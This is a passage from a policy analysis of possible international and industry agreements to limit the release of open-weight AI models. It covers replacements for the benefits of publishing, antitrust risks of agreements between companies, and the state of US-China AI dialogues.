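Neither notice period is designed for open weights. A data centre takes time to build, but a developer can keep a finished model ready and upload it on the day the notice expires. The period should therefore depend on how quickly defenders can prepare. If the departing state gave defenders access to its unpublished models as soon as it announced its exit, then at Commey's illustrative rate a defender would have a 57% chance of putting them to use within four months and a 92% chance within twelve.

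A fixed end date has a similar problem. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse may prepare to expand as soon as it does. Under a publication ban, they could build up several generations of models, then release them all in the same week. The agreement could prevent this by scheduling the releases, starting with the oldest and weakest models.

### What could replace each benefit of publishing?

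An agreement is more likely to last if those who give up publishing can get most of what they wanted in another way.

| Reason for publishing or wanting open weights | Possible replacement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that a foreign supplier will cut off access | Guaranteed access to closed models from several countries | Governments may doubt the guarantee |
| Winning users and setting standards | Freedom to publish below the threshold, with rivals under the same limit | Customers may pay most for the hardest tasks |
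| Using other companies' computers | Private licences for hosts | People who run models themselves lose access |
| Reputation and recruitment | Published research and results from shared tests | Outsiders can't examine the model |
| Selling chips or cloud computing | Good open models below the threshold, or more licences to export chips | Exported chips also help rivals train models |
| Answering a rival's open models | The same limit for the rival | The rival has to comply |

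Dependent states would be the easiest to satisfy in principle. Singapore, for example, needs models that it can adapt and that nobody can switch off. A limit on only the most capable models would probably still allow most of its uses. For the rest, an international body could hold copies of closed models and keep them running if a supplier withdrew them without good reason. The June 2026 order made American promises less credible, so the arrangement would need suppliers from at least two rival countries. Each extra copy would also increase the risk of theft.

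China would probably want limits on closed models as well. Its companies publish most of the strongest open models, so a ban on publication alone would hurt them more than OpenAI or Anthropic. The United States could offer equal testing for closed models, or a pause at the same level of capability. It could also relax other restrictions. Graylin found that the Chinese side most often asked for companies to be removed from American sanctions and export-control lists, and also asked for access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. He thinks removing a few less sensitive companies as a trial could be worthwhile because the United States could reverse it. Sceptics reply that this would give China real capability in exchange for goodwill.

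Paying developers to keep weights private is simple, but a company might train a dangerous model mainly to collect the payment, or exaggerate what it would have earned by publishing. Governments could avoid some of this by paying for a useful service instead, such as access to the unpublished model for hospitals, small software projects and others who need help with defence. Under that arrangement, Moonshot would have earned money from K3 without publishing it, and the amount would have depended on how many defenders used the model.

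Some motives for releasing open weights would remain under such an agreement. A company that publishes weights to destroy a closed competitor's profits gains nothing from an arrangement that protects those profits. Matching limits would keep the competitor from pulling further ahead but still let it charge for its best model. A state that doesn't want to depend on any foreign supplier won't accept guaranteed access instead, however many suppliers offer it.

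People who believe that a few companies shouldn't control the most powerful AI are the hardest to satisfy. Mark Zuckerberg has given this reason for publishing models, and the computer scientist Ion Stoica raised the same concern with Hall. Money doesn't address their objection. Public oversight of closed developers might reduce it, but an agreement that keeps the best models in a few hands would still produce the result they oppose. Governments would have to outvote or overrule them, which is easier to justify if the limit covers few models and expires unless renewed.

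### Agreements between companies

Developers could try to agree among themselves, but antitrust law makes this risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one.

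The subscribers will have to prove that there was an agreement, since companies can support the same policy without conspiring. If there was one, good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled on a case against a professional association that had forbidden engineers to compete on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors can't defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

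A joint promise to withhold weights would face a similar objection, because it would deprive customers of free products. Sharing test methods is legally safer, since each company still decides what to release. Companies may also ask a government to limit all of them, and obeying the resulting law is not in itself a conspiracy.

In the United States, the Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervised. It is uncertain whether officials would use this for open weights. When the US Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators.

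### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks but have written down very little. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their delegations' exchanges during trade consultations in September as candid, in-depth and constructive. At the summit in Washington that followed, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and the next exchange was due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

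The incident channel is the most practical result so far. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. For open weights, an alert would be useful only if it came before publication, while the developer could still delay the release.

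Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should always remain under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment.

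Neither government has announced a commitment on open weights, and it isn't publicly known whether the negotiators discussed them. Hall wrote before the September summit that Chinese open models complicated the talks, because American proposals tended to assume that developers keep control of their models. Any agreement will also have to cover open models, which developers can't control once the weights are released.

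Progress could depend on which risks an agreement covers. Graylin expects Chinese officials to show little interest in proposals about AI escaping human control, and more interest in keeping cyber, biological and chemical weapons away from criminals and terrorists. That would favour a narrow ban like the one Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Triolo is more optimistic about wider cooperation, and thinks Xi's July speech showed that China's safety researchers have gained influence.

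Graylin suggests starting with a shared vocabulary for incidents and a set of tests that both countries recognise. He compares this with the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and rules to avoid collisions while remaining enemies. The people he met in China were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its promises. Graylin thinks the United States also lacks the negotiators to carry out such a technical agreement and the political support at home to sustain it.
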